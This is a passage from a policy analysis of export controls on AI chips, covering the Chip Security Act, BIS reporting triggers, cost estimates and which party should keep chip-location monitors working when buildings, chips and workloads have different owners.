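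The argument about trust is harder to settle. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions for export. Foreign makers responded by building satellites without American parts. He fears the same will happen with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

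The satellite case shows that export rules can push buyers toward other suppliers, but the 1998 law put satellites under the same rules as missiles, a much heavier burden than an inventory or a location check. Huawei's growth is also weak evidence about tracking, because the United States restricts sales of the best chips in the market where it happened. Sales in countries that can choose freely between American and Chinese chips would be a better test. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* took a middle position on an earlier draft of the bill, which it said put off the most intrusive measures until after a feasibility study but could still erode trust if officials designed it badly.

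The public cost estimate doesn't resolve the dispute either. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031, and that the private-sector mandate would cost less than $214 million a year. But that mandate covers only requests for information from companies that don't need a license. Exporters already need permission to sell these chips, so the legal definition of a mandate excludes their spending on security mechanisms, and the industry's total cost could be much larger.

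### Which events should trigger a report

Few reporting duties specific to AI hardware were in force in December 2026. The table separates duties under U.S. export rules from those that governments or researchers have proposed.

| Event | In force | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Monthly reports on license-free deliveries to U.S.-headquartered companies in five countries | Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose GPU imports and power use |
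| Transfer or resale | A license, where the export rules require one | A security mechanism under the Chip Security Act; an entry in a chip register |
| New customer or use | BIS authorization if a foreign data center begins a restricted use | Declarations of workloads under a treaty |
| Major refresh | Only the export rules for the new chips | Advance notice to the verifier |
| Retirement | Only the export rules, if someone resells the chips | Proof of destruction or a new owner |
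| Monitoring failure | No general duty | A report to BIS under the Chip Security Act |

The November rule introduced the most unusual of these triggers. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can require a license if their use changes. A data center might buy 1,000 H100s for local customers and later rent them all to a Chinese company. The operator would then need authorization, even though no chip had moved. A register of locations wouldn't reveal the change, so the exporter has to tell the buyer about the requirement in advance and keep records of how the data center checks its customers. The rule also adds up capacity across linked data centers, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting work among sites.

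The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department decide whether chip makers must report suspected diversion to the government. The Standard describes these reports as mandatory, which they were in the committee's March version, but in June "includes" was changed to "may include." If Commerce required reports, one would be due when a security mechanism failed to confirm that a chip hadn't been diverted, or when someone found signs of tampering. Companies would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism.

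The length of that grace period would greatly affect how many reports BIS receives. At the failure rate used earlier, ten sites with 100,000 chips each would together have about 250 failures a day. If every failure led to a report, each of the ten new BIS employees would receive about 25 a day, most of them about broken hardware. The Budget Office's list of their duties doesn't include following up on these reports.

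Separating routine failures from suspicious ones would be more practical. Operators could log each chip failure on the day it happened and send a monthly summary. They would report immediately if they found tampering, if a removed chip hadn't reached its destination within 30 days, or if many chips stopped responding at once outside planned maintenance.

A major refresh should trigger its own reporting duty, defined without reference to chip models. When the 100-megawatt site described earlier replaces its H100s with GB200s, its computing capacity rises 76%, but a rule based on megawatts would miss the increase and one based on chip counts would record a reduction. The duty should instead apply to any planned change in total computing capacity above a set threshold, perhaps 10% within three months. The operator would have to give notice before the work began, while inspectors could still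 check the old equipment.

### When the building, chips and workload have different owners

A property company may own a data center, a cloud company the chips inside it, and an AI developer the model running on them. A lender may also have a claim on the chips. The June version of the Act doesn't specify which of them must keep a monitor working. It directs Commerce to seek public comment on which categories of people the requirement should cover, and gives unnamed "persons" time to repair a failed mechanism.

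Even existing duties can be unclear. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) states that U.S.-headquartered recipients in the five countries must file the monthly reports. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) assigns the reports to whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips. The recipient and the exporter may be the same company in some deals, but in others each might assume that the other had reported.

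One solution is to assign each duty to the party that controls the relevant equipment or information. The division below is a suggestion based on who can do the work, not a summary of any law.

| Party | Duty | Cost it would bear |
|---|---|---|
| Building owner | Keep meter positions, cable routes and inspection space available | Permanent fittings, recovered through rent |
| Chip owner | Keep records, install updates, report failures and replace monitors at each refresh | Equipment and visits that depend on the chips |
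| Cloud customer | Disclose its identity and ultimate owner; declare workloads where the law requires it | Its own records, plus a share of other costs through rental prices |
| Chip maker | Provide keys, reference values and security updates | Support for a set period after the last sale |
| Regulator or verifier | Run landmark servers, inspect sites and check instruments | Public funds or license fees |

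The chip owner should have the main duty because it decides when to repair, replace or sell the hardware. Customers may leave within months, and a landlord may not be allowed to open the racks. However, a chip owner might have a reason to interfere with a monitor, so under a treaty the verifier should own the instruments it relies on, much as nuclear inspectors control the certificates for their cameras. Under domestic rules, it may be enough for the chip owner to own the monitoring equipment and for an outside auditor to test it.

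Monitoring could cost customers little. If it added 1% to the price of a $25,000 chip, the extra $250 would come to about 0.6 cents an hour over five years, or roughly 0.3% of the 2024 H100 rental price of about $1.95 an hour. If it added 10%, the rental price would rise by about 3%. These figures assume the chip is rented continuously. If it were rented only half the time, the added cost per paid hour would double.

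Landlords have less to gain because they don't receive the income from the chips, and their tenant might leave before a meter or cable route has paid for itself. A government could require the basic fittings in new buildings and let landlords recover the cost over the life of the building. Contracts should also state who pays for later visits, to avoid a funding gap like the one in Britain's meter program.

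Any such division could break down in a bankruptcy. If a cloud company failed, its lender might take the chips and sell them quickly while the landlord cut off the power, and nobody would answer location checks. The law could transfer monitoring duties to whoever takes possession of the chips and require owners to set aside enough money for a final inventory. Without that money, inspectors might have to pay for the inventory themselves or lose track of the chips in the building.
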